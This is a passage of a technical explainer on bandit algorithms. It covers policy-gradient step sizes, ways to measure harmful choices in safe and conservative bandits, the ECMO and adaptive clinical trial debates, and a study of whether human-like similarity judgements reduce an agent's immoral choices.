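The result is 1 if the agent pulled every arm equally often and 0 if it left out at least one arm in every run. An agent that chooses at random scores below 1 because some arm gets fewer pulls by chance. With five arms and 100 rounds, it scores about 0.74.

The table shows both statistics for the classical algorithms on the hard bandit, over 1,000 runs each.

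| Agent | Suffix failures, 100 rounds | Suffix failures, 200 rounds | $K\cdot$MinFrac, 100 rounds | $K\cdot$MinFrac, 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 48% | 47% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| UCB | 2% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0% | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Doubling the horizon hardly changes the greedy agent's suffix failures, as expected if most of them are permanent. $K\cdot$MinFrac falls for all three agents as they stop choosing bad arms. The researchers diagnose a uniform-like failure when $K\cdot$MinFrac doesn't fall over time and stays well above the values for UCB and Thompson sampling. Most of the language models they tested showed either suffix failures or uniform-like failures.

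An agent can pass both checks and still perform poorly. For example, an agent might ignore two of the five arms and divide its pulls equally among the best arm and two bad ones. It would have no suffix failures and a $K\cdot$MinFrac of 0, but it would pull a bad arm in two rounds out of three.

### Policy gradient on a bandit

Greedy agents, UCB and Thompson sampling all keep an estimate or a belief for each arm. A policy-gradient agent instead adjusts the probabilities of its choices directly, and developers use methods of this family to train robots and language models. On a bandit, the standard version gives each arm a number $\theta(a)$, called its preference, and pulls arm $a$ with probability

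$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}},$$

a formula known as softmax. All preferences start at 0. After pulling arm $a_t$ and receiving reward $r_t$, the agent changes every preference by

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[a = a_t] - \pi(a)\bigr)\, r_t,$$

where the bracket $\mathbf{1}[a=a_t]$ is 1 for the arm it pulled and 0 for the others. The step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate, controls how strongly one reward shifts the probabilities.

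When two arms have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, $\eta$ strongly affects how soon the agent recovers from an unlucky start. A failure gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing, so the agent first shifts towards whichever arm succeeds first, which is the worse arm in 40% of runs. With $\eta = 1$, that success raises the worse arm's probability from 50% to 73%, and the agent will soon try the better arm. With $\eta = 10$, it raises the probability to 99.995%. The agent then goes the next 1,000 rounds without pulling the better arm in about 96% of runs that start this way, and more than 700,000 rounds in half of all runs that start this way.

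Mei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Small steps no more* that the agent's probability of pulling the best arm still goes to 1 with any constant step size, however large, in all runs except a set with probability zero. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two arms have the same mean. Earlier proofs required step sizes small enough to limit the noise, which meant at most about 0.00007 for the four-armed bandit in the paper's experiments.

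This is because the updates shrink as the agent becomes more certain. When it pulls an arm it already chooses 99.995% of the time, the factor $1-\pi(a)$ makes the change in that arm's preference tiny. The combined probability of the other arms therefore can't fall faster than about $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so the agent keeps pulling at least one other arm forever. In the example with $\eta = 10$, a single success on the better arm is usually enough to reverse the agent's preference. Some faster variants of policy gradient don't shrink their updates in this way and can settle permanently on a worse arm.

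Mei and colleagues also show that after some round $\tau$, the average loss per round falls at least as fast as $\ln T/T$. But $\tau$ differs from run to run and can be very large. In the example with $\eta = 10$, every wait for the better arm ends, but the average wait is infinite. Although the agent converges in almost every run, its expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as $T^{7/8}$, which is nearly linear. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) includes a similar caveat about its own rate, whose constant depends on the lowest probability the agent ever gives the best arm. In the worst case, softmax methods can take exponential time.

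The experiments in *Small steps no more* show the same trade-off. Mei and colleagues tested the algorithm on four arms with means of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They ran it ten times for each step size $\eta$, with a million rounds per run. With $\eta$ at 1 or 10, all runs converged quickly. With $\eta = 100$, one of the ten runs was still far from the best arm at the end, and with $\eta = 1{,}000$, three were. Among the runs that were not held back by early luck, those with larger steps finished much closer to optimal.

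Work in 2026 has concentrated on expected regret in runs of a given length. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces the separate rounds with a continuous process. Lattimore believes this is a good approximation but does not prove it. With two arms and rewards of variance 1, any constant step size below the gap gives logarithmic regret. With more arms, he proves a regret bound of order $K\ln K\,\ln T/\eta$ for step sizes $\eta$ up to about $\Delta^2/\ln T$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends this result to ordinary rounds under a slightly different condition. Lattimore calls the small step size it requires "disappointing".

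On the hard bandit with 1,000 rounds, the first of these theorems allows a step size of at most 0.00035. At that step size, the best arm's probability would rise from 20% to only about 20.2% by the end of the run. The agent would have hardly begun to learn, and any test would classify the run as a uniform-like failure. Large steps instead produce runs that look like suffix failures.

Lattimore also shows that luck can decide the outcome with much smaller steps than in the example above. He considers a bandit with two nearly equal top arms and many far worse ones. The agent soon abandons the bad arms and shifts their probability to the top two. Unless the step size is of order $\Delta^2$ or less, the agent in effect "picks a winner" between those two at random, long before it has the evidence to tell them apart. If it picks the wrong one, it may keep playing it for the rest of a very long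 run, so expected regret is proportional to the horizon.

Jia and Ouyang (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, where they prove logarithmic regret for considerably larger steps. If all gaps equal $\Delta$ and all rewards have variance $\sigma^2$, any constant step size below $2\Delta/(K\sigma^2)$ is small enough, and on the hard bandit this limit is 0.33. They also show that the continuous version converges to the best arm with any constant step size, even if some of the worse arms are tied.

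The two results are compatible because Jia and Ouyang's bound contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of arms. On the hard bandit, with a step size at half the limit, the constant is about 1,130. An agent that never pulls the best arm has a regret of 200 after 1,000 rounds, so the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 6,000 rounds. With 20 arms and the same gaps, the constant is about 350 billion. Lattimore's example uses enough arms for a constant like this to exceed the largest possible regret.

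An agent could also change its step size during the run. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) starts with a large step and lowers it exponentially, by a total factor of roughly $T$, which requires knowing the horizon. Mei and colleagues suggest slowly increasing the step size instead, because small steps did better early in their experiments and large steps did better late. A decreasing step size reduces noise towards the end of a run, but it gives the most influence to the first few rewards, which can send the agent to the wrong arm.

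## How can a bandit measure harmful choices?

How much a wrong pull matters depends on what the arm does. Suppose one agent pulls an arm with a gap of 0.1 two hundred times, and another pulls an arm with a gap of 2 ten times. Both have a regret of 20. If the arms are headlines, a publisher loses the same number of clicks either way. But if they are drug doses and a gap of 2 means a serious injury, the first agent has given two hundred people a slightly less effective dose, and the second has seriously injured ten people.

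To measure harm separately from regret, an experimenter has to define what counts as harmful and build that definition into the bandit. There are at least four ways to do this, and the same agents can rank differently depending on which one is used.

### Counting pulls below a threshold

The simplest way is to set a harm threshold $c$ and count the pulls of arms whose true mean lies below it:

$$H(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\mu(a_t) < c].$$

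This assumes that a single score captures both benefit and harm, and that someone can say where harm begins. Like regret, the count uses true means, so an unlucky failure on a good arm doesn't add to it.

In the bandit with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, only the third arm falls below a harm threshold of 0.5. In the eight-round example from the first section, the greedy agent and UCB had the same regret, but the greedy agent pulled the harmful arm once and UCB pulled it twice. If both agents continue to round 1,000, the greedy agent, stuck on the second arm, has a regret of about 200 but still only one harmful pull. A rough calculation gives UCB a regret of about 40 and 25 harmful pulls.

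That run makes the greedy agent look less harmful than it is. In 1.6% of runs, only the harmful arm succeeds on the opening pulls, and the greedy agent then pulls it in every remaining round. These runs alone add 16 harmful pulls to its average over 1,000 rounds. As with regret, an average harm count can hide a few runs in which the agent pulls the harmful arm almost every time.

Low regret limits the number of harmful pulls. Each one adds at least $\mu^* - c$ to regret, so $H(T)$ can't exceed $R(T)/(\mu^*-c)$. This limit is loose, since a regret of 40 allows up to 133 harmful pulls here. The count is also sensitive to the threshold, because pulls of an arm with a mean of 0.49 count in full and pulls of one with a mean of 0.51 don't count at all. Researchers can report the count for several thresholds, or sum the shortfalls $c - \mu(a_t)$ over harmful pulls instead of counting them.

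### A separate risk for each arm

A drug can work well and still have serious side effects, which a single score may hide. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, therefore give each arm two unknown means, a reward $\mu(a)$ and a risk $\nu(a)$. Every pull returns a noisy reading of both. The experimenter sets a tolerated risk $\tau$, and any arm with a higher risk is unsafe. If $\mu_s^*$ is the mean reward of the best safe arm, regret becomes

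$$R_s(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\bigl(\mu_s^* - \mu(a_t),\; \nu(a_t) - \tau\bigr).$$

The loss from each pull is the shortfall in reward or the excess risk, whichever is larger, so a high reward can't make up for excess risk. Chen and colleagues also count the pulls of unsafe arms. The method assumes that the agent can observe risk on every pull, as a doctor does by recording side effects.

The limit applies to each pull because a limit on the total permits deliberate harm. Suppose one arm has a reward of 0.5 and no risk, and another has a reward of 1 and a risk of 1. If total risk over 1,000 rounds must stay below 100, the plan with the highest reward pulls the dangerous arm about 100 times. In a clinical trial, that would mean knowingly harming about 100 patients because the average risk is still acceptable.

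Their agent follows a rule that they call doubly optimistic. After trying each arm once, it takes two steps in every round:

1. It works out the lowest plausible risk of each arm and sets aside any arm for which even this figure is above $\tau$.
2. Among the remaining arms, it pulls the one with the highest plausible reward.

So the agent treats an arm as safe until the evidence shows that it is unsafe. If it avoided every arm that might be unsafe, it would have no arm to pull at the start unless it already knew that one was safe.

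Chen and colleagues prove that the expected number of unsafe pulls grows only logarithmically. In long runs, the limit for an unsafe arm $a$ is about

$$\frac{\ln T}{\max(d_\mu,\, d_\nu)}.$$

Here $d_\nu = d(\nu(a), \tau)$ is the evidence per pull that arm $a$ is unsafe, where $d$ is the divergence used in the Lai–Robbins bound. $d_\mu = d(\mu(a), \mu_s^*)$ is the evidence per pull that the arm has a lower mean reward than the best safe arm, and is set to zero if its mean reward is at least as high.

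The test ran the agent on simulated patients, with response and infection rates taken from a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. With a tolerated infection rate of 21%, the best safe dose is 75 mg.

| Dose | Response rate | Infection rate | Safe at 21%? | Cost of one pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | Yes | 0.109 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | No | 0.129 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | Yes | 0 |
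| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | Yes | 0.004 |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | No | 0.083 |

Under the formula, the agent can pull the 300 mg dose about $52\ln T$ times and the 25 mg dose about $29\ln T$ times. It would need about $146\ln T$ pulls to rule out 25 mg from infections alone, but this dose is also much less effective, which the agent can detect sooner. For 50,000 patients, the two limits add up to about 880 unsafe pulls, and the simulated counts stayed well below these limits.

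As with the Lai–Robbins bound, the number can't be zero for an agent that does well on every bandit of this kind. If the 300 mg dose caused infections in just under 21% of patients, it would be the best choice, and the agent can find out whether it does only by giving it to patients. Chen and colleagues use this argument to derive a lower bound of $\ln T/(d_\mu + d_\nu)$ pulls. For the 300 mg dose, $d_\mu$ is zero, so the lower and upper bounds agree.

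The count depends heavily on how far an arm's risk exceeds the limit. Ignoring differences in reward, the formula gives about four pulls in 1,000 rounds for an arm with a risk of 90% against a limit of 10%, but more pulls than there are rounds for an arm with a risk of 22% against a limit of 21%. Chen and colleagues prefer their regret to the plain count because pulling an arm whose risk is one percentage point over the limit adds only 0.01 to the regret.

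They also compared their agent with two earlier methods that limit risk only on average. In runs of 50,000 rounds, with an unsafe arm that gave as much reward as the best safe one, their agent pulled the unsafe arm about 550 times. The earlier methods pulled it at least 8,000 times.

An obvious variant based on Thompson sampling fails. The agent draws a plausible risk for each arm and excludes the arm if the draw is above $\tau$. If the best safe arm's risk is exactly at the limit, about half of the draws will exclude it, however much evidence the agent has, so regret grows linearly.

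### Staying close to a safe default

A company that experiments with its website may accept some bad choices as long as its income never falls too far. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe one that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Their agent has a default arm with mean reward $\mu_0$, and in every round $t$ its choices so far must satisfy

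$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share it may lose, here 0.1. This assumes that a safe default exists and that later gains can make up for earlier losses.

Suppose the default earns 0.5. Each default pull then earns 0.05 more than the rule requires, and the agent can use this surplus to explore. Pulling an arm with a mean of 0 uses up 0.45, so the agent needs nine default pulls before it can risk an arm it knows nothing about. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm UCB would pull. If pulling it could plausibly make the surplus negative, the agent pulls the default instead. Until the agent has enough evidence to rule out a mean of 0 for the other arms, it explores in only one round in ten.

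A simpler method pulls the default until it has enough reward in reserve to explore for the rest of the run. In the worst case, this multiplies regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB adds only a term of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this order in the worst case. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same idea to bandits with contexts, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) treats several kinds of bandit in one framework.

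The rule protects the company's total, but not the people affected by individual pulls. After 10,000 default pulls, the agent has a surplus of 500, enough for 1,111 pulls of an arm with a mean of 0. The rule may be acceptable for choosing web pages, but it would be a poor one for treating patients.

### Ranking arms by their worst outcomes

The three methods so far use averages, so they can overlook an arm that usually does well and occasionally does terrible damage. Suppose arm A always pays 0.6, while arm B pays 1 in 90% of pulls and −2 in the other 10%. B has the higher mean, 0.7. An experimenter who cares about rare disasters can instead rank arms by the average of their worst outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. For the worst share $q$ of rewards, it is

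$$C_q(a) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q F_a^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_a^{-1}(u)$ is the reward that marks off the lowest share $u$ of the arm's outcomes. With $q = 0.1$, A scores 0.6 and B scores −2. Replacing each arm's mean with $C_q(a)$ in the formula for regret then makes B the costly choice.

This assumes that rewards record how bad an outcome was. With 0/1 rewards and $q = 0.05$, an arm that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time both score 0, because the worst 5% of each arm's outcomes are all failures. Estimating the score also takes many pulls, since only about one in twenty falls in the worst 5%.

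### What it takes to avoid harmful pulls

Without prior knowledge, an agent learns that an arm is harmful only by pulling it. If 10 of 50 unrelated arms are harmful, trying each arm once means 10 harmful pulls under any algorithm, so a better algorithm can reduce only the repeat pulls.

To do better, the agent needs information about an arm that doesn't come from trying it. For example, earlier studies may have ruled out some arms as dangerous. A known safe default helps less, because it gives the agent a fallback without showing which other arms are harmful.

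Similarity between arms can also help. If side effects always increase with the dose, one unsafe dose rules out all higher ones. But a false assumption of this kind can make an agent reject good arms. In the arthritis data, 25 mg has a higher infection rate than 75 mg, perhaps only by chance. An agent that found 25 mg unsafe and relied on the assumption would rule out the best dose without trying it. Wynn and colleagues instead base similarity on people's judgments of which actions are morally alike.

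Advice is another possibility, but it usually costs something, if only the adviser's time. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, include this cost in a bandit that serves as a simple model of an AI system learning what people want. Each arm $a$ produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise. A person favours outcome 1 on that arm to an unknown degree $\theta_a$ between 0 and 1, so the arm's mean reward is

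$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a).$$

The agent sees the outcomes but never the rewards. In any round, it can ask the person about an arm $a$ instead of pulling one. Each question carries a penalty of 1, and the person answers yes with probability $\theta_a$.

The agent can't learn the person's preferences unless it asks. If it starts with uniform beliefs, every arm keeps an expected reward of 0.5, whatever outcomes it has seen. Asking has a reward of −1, so it can never be the best action. Thompson sampling takes only actions that could be the best, so it never asks, and its regret grows linearly. It has the same weakness in the linear bandit described earlier, where it neglects a poor but informative arm.

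Asking at fixed intervals forever also leads to linear regret. Asking and exploring for a fixed period and then exploiting does too, because the agent always has some chance of picking the wrong arm. In simulations with 16 arms, agents that took every action 500 times, including every question, still often missed the best arm.

Information-directed sampling does better. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise

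$$\frac{(\text{expected regret in this round})^2}{\text{expected information gained}},$$

so it will pay for a question if the answer is informative enough. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, and their simulations suggest $\sqrt{T}$. The simulations are better evidence for runs of ordinary length, because with 16 arms the proven bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about a billion rounds.

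The agent learns from the person's answers which outcomes are unwelcome, but it still has to pull an arm to learn which outcome that arm tends to produce. To avoid the first harmful pull, the agent would need advice about the arms' effects, such as a pharmacist's warning about a dose.

### The ECMO trial

Doctors at the University of Michigan faced this problem in the early 1980s. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports their trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood while the lungs rest. The patients were newborns estimated to have at least an 80% chance of dying. The doctors didn't want to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants, so they used a method called randomised play-the-winner.

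It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. A random draw decides each infant's treatment, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the infant survives, the team adds a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, a ball for the other one. The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which brought the odds to three to one in favour of ECMO. All later draws assigned ECMO.

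Randomisation stopped, as planned, once the team had added ten balls of one kind. By then nine infants had received ECMO, and two more received it afterwards. All eleven survived, one with severe neurological damage after a brain haemorrhage. The one infant given conventional treatment died.

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival", but it drew heavy criticism, according to the review *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*. One death is almost no evidence of how often such infants survive without ECMO. The comparison therefore relied on older records from the same hospital, where more than 90% of infants who met the criteria had died. Those records could be a poor guide to other hospitals. In a second trial, in Boston, six of ten infants survived on conventional treatment and 28 of 29 survived on ECMO.

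*Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that consent was also controversial. Bartlett and colleagues asked parents for consent only after randomisation, and only if their child was to receive ECMO. They wanted to spare families a confusing choice, but the parents of the infant on conventional treatment were therefore not asked to consent to the trial.

Bartlett and colleagues later thought that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. If ECMO always succeeds and conventional treatment always fails, a trial that starts with one pair gives conventional treatment to an average of two of the ten randomised infants, and 36% of such trials give it to at most one. Starting with three pairs raises the average to 3.1 and lowers that percentage to 13%. Under these assumptions, the stronger comparison leads to about one more death per trial on average.

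Wang and Pullman (2001), in *Play-the-Winner Rule and Adaptive Designs of Clinical Trials*, consider adaptive designs morally required in desperate medical situations. But if a trial persuades too few doctors, further trials may give more patients the worse treatment. After four infants died on conventional treatment in Boston, Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, concluded that extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) increases survival. Yet *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still describes its value as controversial because people interpreted the evidence differently. Counting harm in a single trial leaves out the harm in later ones. It also treats a death as one more unit in a sum, although no later success can undo it.

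### Patient benefit and statistical power

*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) measures the conflict between treating patients well and obtaining convincing evidence. It simulates trials with 148 patients, a standard treatment that succeeds 30% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50% of the time. A trial's power is the probability that its final statistical test detects this difference. One rule for assigning patients to treatments uses the Gittins index, which scores each arm by combining its expected success rate with the value of learning more about it.

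| Allocation rule | Patients on the worse treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 74 | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 47 | 64.9 | 80% |
| UCB | 41 | 66.0 | 80% |
| Greedy | 32 | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 19 | 70.2 | 36% |

The Gittins index assigns the fewest patients, 19, to the standard treatment, which is the worse one, and comes within four successes of the maximum of 74. But 19 patients are too few for a good estimate of the standard treatment's success rate. The estimate is also biased, because the rule, like a greedy agent, can stop using a treatment after a run of bad luck. The standard treatment's observed success rate averaged 23%, below its true rate of 30%, which exaggerates the benefit of the new treatment.

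Which rule is better depends on how many patients will need treatment after the trial. Compared with equal randomisation, the Gittins rule gains 11 successes during the trial. But if doctors adopt the new treatment only when the trial detects its advantage, the Gittins rule also lowers the chance of adoption by about 45 percentage points. Each later patient then loses an average of 0.2 × 0.445, or about 0.09, successes, which cancels the gain after about 124 patients. Equal randomisation is therefore clearly better for a common disease, but the Gittins rule may be better for a very rare one, where Villar and colleagues also expect less controversy over putting trial patients first.

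UCB offers a much better compromise, with seven more successes than equal randomisation and almost the same power. The power figure slightly overstates its performance, though, because its test also gave more false positives (6.2% compared with 5.2%).

With more treatments, the conflict can largely disappear. In simulations with 423 patients, one effective new treatment, two ineffective ones and a control, Thompson sampling produced more successes than equal randomisation (172 against 148) and had higher power (88% against 81%). Villar and colleagues also tested a design that gives every fourth patient the control treatment and assigns the rest by the Gittins index. It produced 182 successes with a power of 92.5%, while the plain Gittins rule produced 198 successes but had a power of only 43%.

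These rules still face practical obstacles. The Gittins rule needs each patient's result before the next patient arrives, which is possible only if outcomes appear quickly or recruitment is slow. It also rarely chooses at random, so a sponsor might be able to predict the next treatment and select patients to suit it. Villar and colleagues reported in 2015 that no real trial had yet used these bandit methods. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) describes continuing reluctance, citing concerns about lost statistical power, difficult analysis and regulatory approval. It proposes a design whose confirmatory phase is devoted entirely to exploration.

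## Do human-like similarity judgements reduce harmful choices while an agent learns?

An agent that knows which actions are alike may need only one bad experience to avoid a whole group of them. Wynn and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment published at NeurIPS in 2024. They imagine a robot assistant whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The owner wants the robot to conclude that it shouldn't steal other things either, without stealing them first.

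Whether the robot draws that conclusion depends on which actions it treats as similar. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a program, represent the same things in the same way. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists the correlation between the two systems' similarity ratings as one of the standard measures. Wynn and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. It is 1 if both systems rank all pairs of actions in the same order from least to most similar, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

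### How one reward affects other predictions

A similarity matrix is a table with a number for every pair of actions. When a learning program uses the matrix as a kernel, it needs no other description of the actions. It predicts the reward of an action $x$ as

$$\hat r(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

where the $x_i$ are the actions it has tried, $k$ is the similarity from the table, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are set to fit the rewards so far. Wynn and colleagues used three programs of this kind. Kernel regression fits the weights by least squares, support vector regression ignores errors below a set size, and Gaussian process regression also calculates how uncertain each prediction is.

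For a Gaussian process that starts with a prediction of 0 for every action, the effect of a single reward is easy to calculate. If the noise has variance 1 and action $i$ has just given reward $r$, the prediction for any action $j$ becomes

$$\hat r(j) = \frac{k(i,j)}{k(i,i)+1}\; r.$$

In the simulations, every action has a morality score between −3 and 3, and the similarity of two actions is 6 minus the difference between their scores. Wynn and colleagues give the examples of stealing a wallet (−2), walking a neighbour's dog (1) and saving a life (3). If the agent steals the wallet and receives −2, its predictions fall to −1.71 for stealing the wallet, −0.86 for walking the dog and −0.29 for saving a life, so it ranks all three correctly after trying only the worst.

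The agent spreads rewards between actions just as readily when the similarities are wrong. If the matrix rates some other theft as similar to saving a life, the agent's prediction for that theft will also be only −0.29, and a later reward for saving a life will make the theft look attractive.

### The simulated runs

Each simulated run has 50 actions with random scores. In every round, the agent chooses one of ten of these actions by Thompson sampling over its predicted rewards. It then receives that action's score plus noise with variance 1 and updates its predictions. The run ends when the agent has chosen the best available action five times in a row. A choice counts as immoral if the action's score is below 0.

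To lower representational alignment, the researchers replaced the scores of between 0 and 50 actions with random ones and calculated similarities from the altered scores, while rewards still followed the true scores. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the alignment of each similarity matrix and five measures of performance, over more than 2,300 runs.

| Measure | Support vector regression | Kernel regression | Gaussian process |
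|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per round | 0.750 | 0.711 | 0.647 |
| Different actions tried | −0.765 | −0.753 | −0.663 |
| Choices other than the best on offer | −0.751 | −0.730 | −0.645 |
| Immoral choices | −0.798 | −0.749 | −0.696 |
| Rounds to convergence | −0.737 | −0.721 | −0.611 |

Agents with more accurate similarity judgements earned more reward, converged sooner, tried fewer actions and made fewer immoral choices. Trying fewer actions was a good sign here, because the agents could rule out some actions without trying them.

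When the similarities were poor enough, the agents did worse than a Thompson sampling baseline that used none. Wynn and colleagues point out this crossover but don't give a number for it. Work on bandits with an imperfect kernel suggests that it also depends on the length of the run. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) assumes that the true rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ from some function that fits the kernel. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it limits regret over $T$ rounds to about

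$$\sqrt{\gamma_T\, T} + \varepsilon T,$$

where $\gamma_T$ measures how much there is to learn and is small when similarities tie the actions closely together. An earlier limit, from work on the same problem in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021), multiplied the error term by a further $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

The first term favours an agent that uses similarities, but the second grows linearly with the number of rounds, $T$. An agent that treats $K$ actions as unrelated has a worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$, which $\varepsilon T$ overtakes at $T = K/\varepsilon^2$. With 50 actions and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 5,000 rounds. This figure is only a rough guide because it compares upper limits without their constants. Still, it shows how a matrix that helps in a short run could increase regret if the run continues for long enough.

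### What the simulations build in

In the simulations, the perfect similarities are calculated from the reward scores. An agent that knows how far apart all the scores are can place the actions in order on a line, and only has to find out which end is good. One pull near each end is usually enough, since noise reverses the order of two actions 5 points apart only about once in 5,000 times. The perfectly aligned agent therefore starts with most of the information it needs, and the simulation shows how performance declines as that information becomes less accurate. It can't show that human similarity judgments contain such information.

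The five measures also overlap, so their correlations are not five independent pieces of evidence. Three are counts that grow until the run stops, and a fourth is the length of the run. If two agents both choose an immoral action in one round out of ten, but one converges after 20 rounds and the other after 200, the first makes two immoral choices and the second makes 20, although neither is more careful.

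Mean reward has a similar problem, because every run ends with five choices of the best option, which raise the mean more in a shorter run. The best of ten random scores averages 2.45. If an agent averaged 0 in all other rounds, its mean reward would be 0.61 in a run of 20 rounds and 0.06 in a run of 200. To separate safety from speed, one could compare the share of immoral choices in, say, the first 20 rounds of every run.

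The comparison with Thompson sampling isn't fair either. The kernel agents receive a score with noise, but the baseline receives only a success or a failure, with a success probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

for an action with score $m$. Actions with scores of 2 and 3 then succeed 88% and 95% of the time. By the rule from the second section, an agent needs about 117 pulls of each to tell them apart, compared with 8 pulls of each if it sees the scores with their noise. The baseline therefore lacks similarities and also gets much less information from each pull. A stronger baseline would probably move the crossover to a higher level of alignment. The natural choice is the same kernel learner with the same rewards and a matrix in which each action is similar only to itself.

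None of this affects the correlations in the table, which don't involve the baseline. But the alignment figures are hard to apply to other kinds of matrix. By a rough calculation, replacing 20 of the 50 scores gives an alignment of about 0.4 but leaves the similarities among the other 30 actions perfect. A language model with the same alignment may instead be slightly wrong about nearly every pair.

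### Ratings from people

The second part of the study removes the circularity by collecting similarities and values separately. Its 50 actions come from the justice section of ETHICS, a dataset of short moral scenarios, and include "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". In one survey, 200 people rated the similarity of pairs of actions from 0 to 100, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and difficulty, with 20 people for each quality. The average rating became the action's true score, and any score below 50 counted as bad.

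The researchers then built similarity matrices from 20 language models. For 16 of them, they turned each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the lists. They asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate the pairs directly. Agreement with the human ratings ranged from 0.063 to 0.396, with GPT-4 highest. Each matrix served as the kernel for a kernel regression agent.

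The agent first had 1,000 rounds to learn about 25 of the actions, with ten on offer each time. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Wynn and colleagues reported only mean reward and bad choices for these phases, because they considered the other three measures uninformative once the number of rounds was fixed. That makes sense for coverage, since even random choice tries all 25 actions in about 95 rounds on average. Time to convergence would still be usable if they separately counted the runs that never converged. A count of choices other than the best on offer is easier to interpret when all runs have the same length.

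They also predicted which similarities should matter most. In their simplest case, the agent knows the rewards $y_0$ and $y_1$ of two actions and predicts a third as

$$\hat y = \frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+c_p},$$

where $c_g$ is the similarity of the new action to each known one, $c_p$ is the similarity between the known ones, and $\sigma^2$ is each action's similarity to itself. Suppose both rewards are −2, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and both similarities are 0.5. The prediction is −1.33. Lowering $c_g$ to 0.2 changes it by 0.80, while lowering $c_p$ to 0.2 changes it by only 0.33. Errors in the similarities between known and new actions should therefore do more damage. The extension to more actions still assumes that all similarities of each kind are equal, so it is a guide to real ratings rather than a proof about them.

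The table shows the correlation between alignment and the number of bad choices. A negative number means that agents with more human-like similarity judgements tended to make fewer bad choices. The columns differ in which pairs of actions the researchers used to measure alignment.

| Quality | Learning: all pairs | Learning: pairs among the 25 learned | New actions: all pairs | New actions: pairs linking learned and new |
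|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.139 | −0.123 | −0.691 | −0.774 |
| Compassion | 0.132 | −0.096 | −0.564 | −0.671 |
| Integrity | 0.218 | 0.002 | −0.506 | −0.692 |
| Loyalty | 0.095 | −0.147 | −0.561 | −0.714 |
| Fairness | −0.180 | −0.304 | −0.340 | −0.580 |
| Honesty | −0.122 | −0.245 | −0.293 | −0.528 |
| Social status | −0.188 | −0.298 | −0.662 | −0.775 |
| Popularity | −0.204 | −0.270 | −0.577 | −0.712 |
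| Enjoyability | −0.151 | −0.149 | −0.222 | −0.483 |
| Difficulty | −0.174 | −0.311 | 0.222 | 0.070 |

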